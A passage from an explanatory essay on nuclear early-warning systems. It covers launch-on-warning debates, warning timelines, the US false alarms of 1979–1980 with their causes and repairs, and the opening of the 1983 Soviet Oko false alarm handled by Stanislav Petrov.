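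1. Satellites detect an infrared signal, and the system compares it with recorded signals from Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground produce similar signals, so many detections need checking.
2. Duty officers at the four command posts hold a missile display conference to evaluate the data. It ends when NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat to North America.
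3. If a threat seems possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They can order steps that help the forces survive, such as preparing an airborne command post for take-off.
4. If the threat persists, a missile attack conference brings in the president. Nobody had ever convened one when the senators reported.
5. The president decides whether to retaliate. If so, the command centre sends the forces a short encrypted message.
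6. Launch crews decode the message, check that it is authentic and fire.

Radars report while the officers confer. Pave Paws should detect SLBMs within minutes of launch, and BMEWS should detect ICBMs several minutes after that.

No complete official timetable is public, and published estimates of the last two steps conflict. In a 1970s report, analysts at the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas allowed 4 minutes to decode and transmit the launch command and 11 for the crews to carry it out. They explained that the air force had lengthened the crews' part from 6 minutes so that no crew would fire before the others were ready. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading critic of these procedures, told the National Security Archive that launching took 3 minutes at most. A 1975 RAND report estimated that missiles would reach high altitude about 7 minutes after the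 president's decision.

These differences matter because the longer it takes to carry out a decision, the less time leaders have to make it. The table assumes a 30-minute flight and a satellite that detects the launch at once. In the last column, leaders also wait for a radar to confirm the attack 15 minutes before impact, a time implied by the early BMEWS figures.

| Time from decision to launch | Left after satellite detection | Left after radar confirmation |
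|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (McDonnell Douglas) | 15 minutes | None |
| 7 minutes (RAND, to high altitude) | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 3 minutes (Blair) | 27 minutes | 12 minutes |

The conferences and the president's deliberation must fit into the remaining time. Carter administration officials who criticised rapid launch accepted that a president could decide "in a few minutes" but thought no president should have to.

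Submarines could shorten the time further. In the 1970s Soviet SLBMs were too inaccurate to destroy missile silos, but they could hit bomber bases, radars and Washington. The president might therefore have under 10 minutes to act, even if the silos would not be hit for 30. In 1968 planners at the Strategic Air Command also worried about a "pindown" attack, in which SLBM warheads would explode above the silos and keep the American missiles from launching until Soviet ICBMs arrived.

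Even with extra minutes of warning, a president may not be sure that an attack is real. In 1970, after engineers had successfully tested the new satellite system, a Pentagon review panel doubted that any president could be sure an attack was in progress without confirmation of nuclear explosions. Carter described detectors that the United States planned to put on its navigation satellites to provide that confirmation. They would record SLBM explosions on American soil 10 to 20 minutes before the more accurate ICBMs arrived. That evidence would be much stronger than a radar track, but it would come this early only if the attack included SLBMs, and it would be useful only if the president or a successor survived them.

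### Two kinds of sensor, one set of computers

Dual phenomenology combines infrared satellites with radars because they detect different physical signals, so each can reveal the other's typical errors. If a warm object on the ground looks like a rocket motor to a satellite, radar will not show anything flying towards the United States. Space debris may produce a radar echo like a warhead's, but no satellite will have recorded a matching launch.

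The United States took no significant action on a satellite detection until another source verified it, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Waiting for verification could use up the time needed to respond, especially to missiles launched from submarines. Officers therefore took some precautions on less evidence, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft.

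McDonnell Douglas analysts considered the chance of a false alarm from any one system negligible, and the chance of matching false alarms from two different systems "infinitesimal". The second estimate, like the earlier calculation, holds only if the sensors fail independently. The analysts considered only sensor errors, although sensor reports pass through computers and communication links before anyone reads them.

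In 1980, the satellites and Pave Paws sent data directly to all four command posts, but every other sensor reported only to NORAD, whose computers processed the data and sent the results to the other three posts. An error at NORAD could therefore display an attack that no sensor had detected, as happened when test data entered a NORAD computer in 1979 and when a circuit failed in its communications equipment in 1980. Dual phenomenology could not stop such an error, because the false report entered the system after the point where the two sensors' reports could be compared.

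The separate sensors still helped officers reject the 1980 alarms. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at the other command posts noticed that the displays fed directly by the sensors showed no missiles. Data from separate sensors therefore has to stay independent until it reaches the people who judge the warning.

Dual phenomenology also cannot establish a missile's purpose. A satellite and a radar may both correctly detect a rocket that is carrying a scientific instrument or was launched as part of a military exercise.

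### Launch on warning

Launch on warning requires missiles that can launch quickly and sensors that detect an attack early. The United States acquired the missiles first. In October 1962 the air force secretary, Eugene Zuckert, told President Kennedy that the first 20 Minuteman ICBMs could launch in 30 seconds once on normal alert. Satellites provided the rest of the warning time a decade later. Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, and by the end of the 1970s the official war plan included it. Officials often called it "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave that term the same definition as launch on warning, though some planners used it for a launch that waited for firmer confirmation.

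The option appealed to planners because Soviet warheads, however accurate, would hit empty silos if the American missiles had already launched. Harold Brown, a physicist who took part in the SALT arms talks and later became defence secretary, argued in 1970 that the capability would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. In Schelling's terms, the capability raises *R*, the chance that warning defeats a surprise attack.

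Brown did not necessarily want the United States to commit itself to launching. The 1975 RAND report similarly recommended that the air force develop the capability but not announce a policy of using it. In his directive on nuclear planning, President Reagan likewise told planners not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond.

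Constant readiness may also prevent one kind of crisis. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, reports that the United States keeps its missiles ready partly because putting them back on alert during a confrontation might look to an enemy like preparation to attack. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, thought the risk of a mistaken launch more important and called for an end to constant alert. Both dangers are plausible, but constant alert exposes missiles to false alarms every day and not only in a crisis, when restoring alert would be dangerous.

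Opponents of launch on warning have objected mainly that it makes an irreversible decision depend on sensors and computers. A missile cannot turn back as a bomber can, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) adds that its target cannot be changed after launch. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the White House staff, reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of American radar were false. This radar bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to detect launches beyond the horizon. He expected the new satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. The White House was then preparing to denounce launch on warning as "dangerous and irresponsible", because opponents of missile defences had proposed it as an alternative.

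Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered launch on warning technically workable but opposed it that same year. According to Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*, he feared its consequences after a small or accidental Soviet attack as well as after a false alarm. Better sensors would not remove the danger in the case of a small or accidental attack, because the warning would be correct and the response would still turn a limited disaster into a much larger war.

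William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on President Carter's national security staff, questioned whether the option would work even in a real attack. In 1979 he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough". He also pointed out that the planned strike would hit empty Soviet silos, and that its explosions could destroy American missiles arriving later. He recommended cancelling the option, but his superiors kept it.

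A simple calculation shows how much certainty a launch would require. Let *q* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the harm of losing the land-based missiles in a real attack, and *W* the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching has the lower expected harm only if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*W*, or *q* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*).

Leaders must be more than 90 percent sure an attack is real if a mistaken war is nine times as bad as losing the missiles, and more than 99 percent sure if it is 99 times as bad. The earlier example of a single alarm in a severe crisis, with a 91 percent chance of being real, meets only the lower threshold. Submarines raise the required certainty, because a country that can still retaliate from the sea loses less when its silos are destroyed. But the calculation starts when the alarm sounds, so it leaves out the benefit Brown valued most, discouraging the attack.

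By one account, McNamara told an air force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if ensuring that enough missiles survived took 10,000 Minutemen. In 1970, Paul Nitze thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but feared that vulnerable silos might force the United States into it unless it developed a first-strike capability or moved its missiles to sea. Steinbruner (1984), in *Launch under Attack*, likewise treated the pressure to adopt the strategy as a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance. On this view, better sensors make the strategy easier to carry out but do not fix its cause, the vulnerability of the missiles.

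Each superpower also had to guess what the other would do. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, surprised an American official in 1969 by saying that neither side would wait if it received warning of an attack. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the SALT talks the following year, called launching solely on sensor readings "very dangerous". He thought that leaving Soviet leaders unsure of American plans had some deterrent value, but that the danger of their misunderstanding those plans outweighed it.

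The case for being able to launch under attack is therefore stronger than the case for depending on it. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a credible capability requires crews who rehearse launching, missiles that stay ready, and a president willing to decide within minutes. George W. Bush criticised the high alert levels as a candidate, and Barack Obama as president called for reducing the role of launch under attack, but neither changed the posture.

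### Warning systems in 2026

According to Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026), the United States still depends mainly on infrared satellites and radars for early warning, and still requires two different sources to confirm an incoming missile before it retaliates. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) lists launch on warning as one of three basic wartime contingencies for American forces; another is retaliation after an attack.

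Russia has a similar arrangement, but the evidence is thinner, and few Soviet documents on the subject are available. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, says that Russia, like the United States, relies on dual phenomenology. Soviet officials at first thought their warning systems too poor for a quick launch. Blair judges that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian plans as satellites and radars improved, although the Oko satellites produced a false alarm in 1983. President Putin's public remarks in October 2018 strongly suggested that Russia still plans to strike back on warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported in 2016 that most Russian warheads on high alert were probably on missiles in silos, which are the weapons most likely to be destroyed if Russia waits to launch.

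China is changing the most. For decades it relied on a small force that would retaliate after an attack, so it had little need for rapid warning. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, puts its arsenal at about 620 warheads, up from about 290 in 2019, and counts some 320 new ICBM silos built since 2020. He attributes the expansion mainly to Chinese fears that American weapons and missile defences could leave the country unable to retaliate. The same worry about vulnerable missiles drew American planners to launch on warning.

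The US Defense Department says that China is developing an "early warning counterstrike", which it considers similar to launch on warning. According to Korda, the department's December 2025 report says that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can probably confirm the alert. On those figures, if the missiles took 30 minutes to arrive, China would have about 26 minutes to confirm the attack, decide and launch. Missiles fired from nearby submarines would leave far less time. The Heritage Foundation cites further Pentagon findings that China probably added two warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, and that launching several ICBMs in quick succession in December 2024 demonstrated an ability the strategy requires.

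China has not confirmed that it has adopted the strategy. Its November 2025 arms control white paper mentions improving early warning and rapid response. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that this is less than the Pentagon claims. A 2013 Chinese military textbook described launching after "truly ascertaining" that an enemy had fired nuclear missiles. The 2020 edition dropped that description but still called for high readiness. Cheng concludes that China is probably adopting the strategy, but that nobody outside China knows how many silos it will cover or how much certainty its leaders will require before launching.

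The readiness of the missiles is also disputed. The Pentagon believes that China has put missiles in more than 100 of the new silos, but Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to corroborate this. China cannot retaliate within minutes using a missile that has no warhead, and Kristensen (2026) estimates that it normally keeps most of its warheads in storage. He estimates that perhaps 34 were on missiles in January 2026, but calls that figure highly uncertain. China may therefore have built much of the warning system before it has many weapons ready to launch on warning.

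Analysts disagree about how China would guard against false alarms. Korda infers from its combination of satellites and radars that its system works much like the American and Russian ones. Richter and Tom reply that China can use both kinds of sensor without requiring them to agree. They found Chinese military researchers more interested in merging data from several sensors, often with machine learning, to judge faster and more accurately. Merging can reduce the effect of an error in one sensor, but it can also make it harder for officers to see whether the satellite and the radar each detected a missile, which is a new form of the weakness in the NORAD computers. Richter and Tom's evidence comes largely from technical journals, and they acknowledge that it cannot establish China's actual rules.

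The answer also bears on China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on a correct warning of nuclear attack could be consistent with that promise, since the enemy would already have fired. Launching on a false alarm would break it. Launching on a correct report of incoming missiles might also break it if the missiles turned out to carry conventional warheads, which neither infrared satellites nor radars can reliably tell from nuclear ones.

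## How often did American warning systems raise false alarms, and why?

In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American officers held formal conferences several times a day to check signals from their warning systems. About twice a week, a conference concerned a possible threat to North America. Only a few alarms a year were serious enough to bring in senior commanders, and none led to a missile attack conference with the president. The false alarms came from harmless objects that looked like missiles, test data that reached live displays, and faulty equipment.

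### What the counts include

Hart and Goldwater published the fullest figures, covering January 1979 to June 1980.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences are a poor measure of false alarms, because operators called some of them only because they had changed a sensor's position or settings. The 147 conferences on possible threats are a better measure. They were about three-quarters more frequent in early 1980 than in 1979, and the senators did not explain the rise.

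The routine figures also leave out false messages that began inside a computer or a communications link. NORAD spokesmen thought these occurred two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

Other official counts used different definitions. In March 1978, national security adviser Brzezinski (1978) told President Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven false alarms since 1960. Three months later Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, reported the year's third threat assessment conference. It lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in one of its radar systems. Brzezinski's figure probably left out some alarms of this kind.

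*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. This seems to be a mistake, because a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers kept the alarm below that level.

### Harmless objects that looked like missiles

In October 1960, the new BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, so a late echo of one pulse can look like a prompt echo of the next pulse from a much nearer object. Officers soon realised that the report was false.

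A solar flare caused a different kind of alarm on 23 May 1967. No display showed a missile, but all three BMEWS radars appeared to be jammed. Air force officers at first suspected the Soviet Union, since jamming could have been meant to blind the radars before an attack. Solar forecasters then traced the interference to the flare.

Falling space debris caused false alarms more regularly. For example, at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mt. Hebo, Oregon, reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have called in Brzezinski, Defence Secretary Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer did not do so because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

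Odom, who was on the line, found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the last four or five minutes. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with the same high confidence while accurately following an object falling from orbit. High confidence could therefore mean that a sensor was working properly, even if it had not found a missile.

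Two days after the Mt. Hebo alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported that investigators had found no malfunction. They had also come to think a falling Soviet object was a less likely cause, partly because the software should have recognised one. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to a falling rocket body. Investigators may have found more evidence by then, but they had not settled the cause after two days, and the officers on duty had only minutes to assess the alarm.

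On the evening of 14 March 1980, Soviet submarines fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of their training. The warning system calculates a "fan" of places where a missile might land, and for one missile the fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. By then the Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness and the president's airborne command post had begun to roll. Dual phenomenology could not prevent this alarm, because the launches were real.

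### Test data on live displays

During the Cuban missile crisis, operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, were watching for launches from Cuba. On 28 October 1962 they reported a missile heading for Tampa, Florida, but there was no explosion at the predicted time of impact. Technicians had been running a test tape of a simulated launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators had confused the two.

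Other false alarms went off in periods of high tension. Three days before the Moorestown report, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At a Wisconsin airfield, faulty equipment sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The base commander telephoned Duluth and learned of the mistake, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop the aircraft. In October 1973, with American forces on alert over the war in the Middle East, mechanics repairing the alarm at a Michigan bomber base set it off by accident. False alarms can therefore happen during a crisis, when leaders have less reason to doubt them than in calm periods. A crisis may even cause some, because it puts extra equipment and nervous guards on duty.

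On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live displays at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes it as unmistakably an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. In a report to President Carter, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown acknowledged that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false.

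Doubts arose within about a minute. The satellites were working but had detected no launches, and the radars had found none of the more than 200 SLBMs on NORAD's display. According to Brown, a threat assessment conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The independent sensor reports were especially valuable because the simulation was meant to look like a real attack.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard. Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces increased their alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft. Brown told the president, in a secret message written within two weeks of the event, that no nuclear forces had received orders to increase their alert. The timing and secrecy of the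 message favour his version, although he also had a reason to defend his department.

Brown's timing is also open to question. The National Security Archive reports from declassified records that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. By his account, officers had already rejected the warning by then.

Software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow passed into the live display. Pentagon briefings left reporters with the impression that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 he still did not know whether to blame a person, a computer or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing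 but was refused for lack of money.

### The faulty circuit of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 might become 002 or 200, and different command posts received different numbers. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and showed no attack. Its officers had no display of the messages they were sending to the other posts.

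The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to the president, traces the trouble to 28 May, when the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At about the same time, 9,000 missiles briefly appeared on the system at the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began an investigation.

The fault returned six days later. The timeline below combines Brown's report, the senators' account and Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD paper with the most detailed chronology. The times are Eastern Daylight Time on 3 June, and the sources differ by a minute or so.

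| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | The Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 SLBMs, and 18 seconds later 200. |
| 2:27 | The command's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack. |
| 2:29 | With the display clear again, the command changes its alert posture. Crews shut down their engines at about this time but stay on board. |
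| 2:31 | The same display shows 2,020 ICBMs. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 SLBMs. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference. Soon afterwards the display shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed already. |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 2:49 | The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference. |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
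| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack. |
| 2:57 | The conference ends. |
| 2:58 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert. |

The president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off near Washington. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon, an officer told its crew to hold because the missiles had disappeared from the displays. The Pacific Command's aircraft stayed in the air for several hours.

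NORAD then installed a software check to catch the error and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back and the new check failed to stop it. Displays showed 2,000 ICBMs at the Strategic Air Command, 6 missiles at the Pentagon and 2,020 at the alternate centre. Two minutes later, bomber crews were again running to their aircraft. About a minute and a half after that, NORAD reported that there was no attack, and the missile display conference closed within four minutes of the first false display. The Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

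The official explanation is incomplete, because a circuit that writes only 2s does not account for a display of 9,000 missiles, or of 6. Engineers at Ford Aerospace, a NORAD contractor, concluded that the chip was the cause. But in July Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the statement. There is strong evidence that the false numbers arose in NORAD's communications equipment, since the sensors and NORAD's own screen showed nothing, but weaker evidence of exactly what went wrong there.

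### Brzezinski's telephone call

Robert Gates, a former member of the White House national security staff who later became defence secretary, told the best-known story about these alarms in his 1996 memoir. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the United States had to retaliate. He did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

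It is unclear which alarm this was. The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. Brzezinski gave the date as 19 November 1979 in a 2013 interview, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*, but Hart and Goldwater list no threat assessment conference on that day.

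Gates blamed the alarm on exercise tapes, which fits 9 November. But the hour and the figure of 2,200, which resembles the strings of 2s on the displays, fit 3 June better. Odom also wrote that he had monitored the June conference and found it "eerie". June therefore seems more likely, though Gates or Brzezinski may have merged memories of two alarms. Brown did not mention the call in his reports to the president on the two alarms, so the claim that Brzezinski was within a minute of waking the president rests on his own recollection.

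### Moscow's complaint

On 13 November 1979, the Soviet ambassador delivered a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, which Secretary of State Vance passed to President Carter (Vance 1979). Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wanted such errors excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He was also disturbed by reports that neither the president nor the defence secretary had known about the alarm at the time. No warning system could be completely free of errors, but Washington could change when it told its leaders about alarms.

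American officials suspected a political motive behind Brezhnev's message, since NATO was due to decide in December whether to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told American diplomats to reassure the allies before Moscow could use the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon and Brzezinski took charge of the reply, which called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Moscow answered that it had acted out of "profound and natural concern".

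Marshal Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the concern was reasonable and the reply insulting. He wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. Both governments may have been partly right, since the danger could be real and also useful as propaganda.

Brezhnev's message dealt with the error itself, but American precautions could also have alarmed the Soviet Union. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and start a chain reaction. An official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". It is unclear whether Moscow learned of the November alert from Soviet intelligence or from the newspapers.

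### Repairs

After the November alarm, Brown told the president that testers could no longer connect their computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD also gained a separate test centre in Colorado Springs at a cost of $16 million. The June alarms led to further changes:

- NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which meant temporarily losing some displays used to assess an attack in detail.
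- Engineers changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like blank attack warnings, and added checks to detect corrupted data.
- A new display showed NORAD's officers what they were sending to the other command posts, and NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning.
- Permanent voice links allowed officers at the command posts to tell each other at once about a false display.
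- The Strategic Air Command stopped alerting its crews on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, its duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors.

The GAO judged that NORAD could have prevented the November and June failures. Mistakes like the one at Mt. Hebo could happen again, because no designer can foresee every object a radar might detect. The repairs therefore dealt mainly with test data and faulty equipment.

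The auditors also found deeper problems with NORAD's computers. An upgrade that the air force had begun in 1968 was five years behind schedule. Eight contractors and four air force contract offices had shared the work, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. The air force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also made NORAD use standard military computers, which were not designed to process data as it arrived. Adapting their software took nearly a quarter of NORAD's software resources, and NORAD had to postpone 49 missile warning requirements because it lacked computing capacity.

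Hart and Goldwater blamed the outdated equipment on the government's purchasing rules, complaining that NORAD had to buy warning computers under the same procedures as payroll computers. The GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the false alarms. It attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. The events of June 1980 support the GAO on this point, since buying computers faster would not by itself have changed the message format or let NORAD see the warnings it was sending.

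### Did people correct the machine?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. The electronics produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it". They found that every command post had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different things. The senators thought it prudent to send crews to their aircraft, because bombers have only minutes to escape and starting an engine does not commit anyone to an attack.

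The timeline suggests that procedure shaped the response more than judgement did that night. Brown wrote that duty officers knew "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false. Even so, the Pentagon's officer convened the first conference 14 minutes after the first false display, and raised it to a threat assessment conference ten minutes later. The senators explained this as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference automatically set off further precautions, including the flight of the Pacific Command's aircraft. NORAD had to reject the warning three times before the alert ended.

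The events of 6 June are harder to defend. Everyone knew by then that NORAD's computers could report missiles that did not exist, and NORAD was deliberately running the suspect configuration. The crews still started their engines because the duty officer's instructions at the time were to alert them on any indication of attack. On both days, waiting a minute or two for NORAD's assessment would have made the order unnecessary. In a real attack by submarines close to the coast, that delay could have used up a fifth of the bombers' time to escape. The revised rule meant fewer needless alerts but carried some of this risk.

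On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon's duty officer, who had good reason to distrust a single radar, decided against convening the wider conference that the rules required. That decision supports the senators' confidence in people better than anything that happened in June 1980. The events of that June show that a person in the chain of decision is a weak safeguard if the instructions give them no way to report that the display cannot be trusted.

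The crews were still far from attacking. No bomber taxied on either day in June, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any weapon could be used. The June alarms are evidence that procedure prevailed over judgement in reversible precautions. They provide much less evidence about how people would behave when deciding whether to launch, because no alarm got that far.

The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data was false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They also doubted that a checklist could cover every situation. Brown, too, was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. These concerns are reasonable, but training officers to suspect that false data may hide a real attack also makes it harder for them to dismiss a false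 alarm.

Brown's own confidence fell. According to Brzezinski's summary, Brown had thought the November alarm "vindicated" the system. After June, Brown wrote, "I consider the situation to be very serious", although he still trusted the human safeguards. He promised to be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs with as little publicity as possible. When a White House adviser proposed a study of accidental nuclear war that July, Odom (1980) argued against it in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*. He wrote that the Pentagon had already done a large study, and that another could start debates "we cannot win" about weaknesses in command and warning.

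Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford who studied the alarms, thought officials were too ready to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator. He argued that the same errors could have had worse results during a period of high tension or Soviet missile tests. Real launches like those of 14 March would have appeared on the displays fed directly by the sensors, depriving officers of their best reason for rejecting the false numbers.

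## What happened in the Soviet and Russian false alarms of 1983 and 1995?

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the report was false. On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile fired from a submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear command case. The available evidence suggests that neither alarm came close to causing a launch, although many accounts describe both as narrow escapes from nuclear war. There is much less evidence than for the American alarms, because hardly any Soviet or Russian documents are public.

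### How sunlight could look like a missile launch

Like the American satellites, the Soviet Oko ("eye") satellites detected the infrared radiation of burning rocket motors. But while the American satellites looked down at the Earth, Oko satellites looked across its edge, so that a missile a few miles up would stand out against the blackness of space. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig 2002) explains that this view allowed simpler sensors. It also meant that the satellites did not have to hover over the United States, where they would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory.

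Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day on an elongated orbit that ranged from about 600 kilometres above the southern hemisphere to nearly 40,000 above the northern. It could watch the American missile fields from the right angle for about six hours a day. Constant coverage required at least four satellites, but the designers planned for nine, mainly so that several could watch at once. They knew that sunlight, either direct or reflected from clouds, could blind a satellite, but it was less likely to blind several at the same time. Seven satellites were working in September 1983, so on average fewer than two were watching at any moment.

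The Oko satellite system had a poor record. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried explosive charges that went off if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The armed forces nevertheless accepted Oko for service in 1982. They required it to detect a large attack by ICBMs based in the United States, but not isolated launches. It could not detect missiles fired from submarines.

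Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed how sunlight probably caused the alarm. Oko's sideways view normally reduced glare, because light reflected from clouds had to cross a lot of infrared-absorbing air to reach the satellite. Clouds also usually scatter sunlight in all directions. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, it was still afternoon in Montana, and a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 through the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base pointed straight at the sun. High clouds there would have been above much of the absorbing air, and at such a shallow angle they could have acted as mirrors, sending the satellite many times more light than usual. The alignment occurs near an equinox, and this was the first autumn equinox since Oko had formally entered service.

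The role of high clouds in the 1983 alarm is a guess. Forden and colleagues support it by pointing out that in 1984 the Soviet Union stationed an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit, where it kept pace with the Earth's rotation and viewed the same missile fields from a second angle. This is weak evidence because, according to Podvig's history, the Soviet Union had registered that orbital position in 1981 and planned to start using it in 1982, before the alarm.

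### The night of 26 September 1983

Petrov was 44 and had worked on the satellite system since it began in the 1970s. That night he commanded the shift at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker south of Moscow that received the satellites' signals. He later described the events to the journalist David Hoffman for *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (The Washington Post, 1999).

Just past midnight, an alarm sounded. A red button pulsed on the panel in front of Petrov, and the word "Start" (Russian for "launch") lit up. The computer had classified a signal from one satellite as a missile launch from an American base. Petrov recalled that he and his crew were in shock for 15 seconds. Then the system reported a second launch, and soon three more, all of Minuteman ICBMs.

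A report of a single launch did not normally go straight to the General Staff, the high command of the Soviet armed forces. These reports came so quickly, however, that an automatic alert reached its headquarters before Petrov could judge whether they were genuine. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). But operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches.

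Petrov had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other, and another officer was shouting at him down the line to stay calm and do his job. Less than five minutes after the first alarm, he decided it was false and told the others so.

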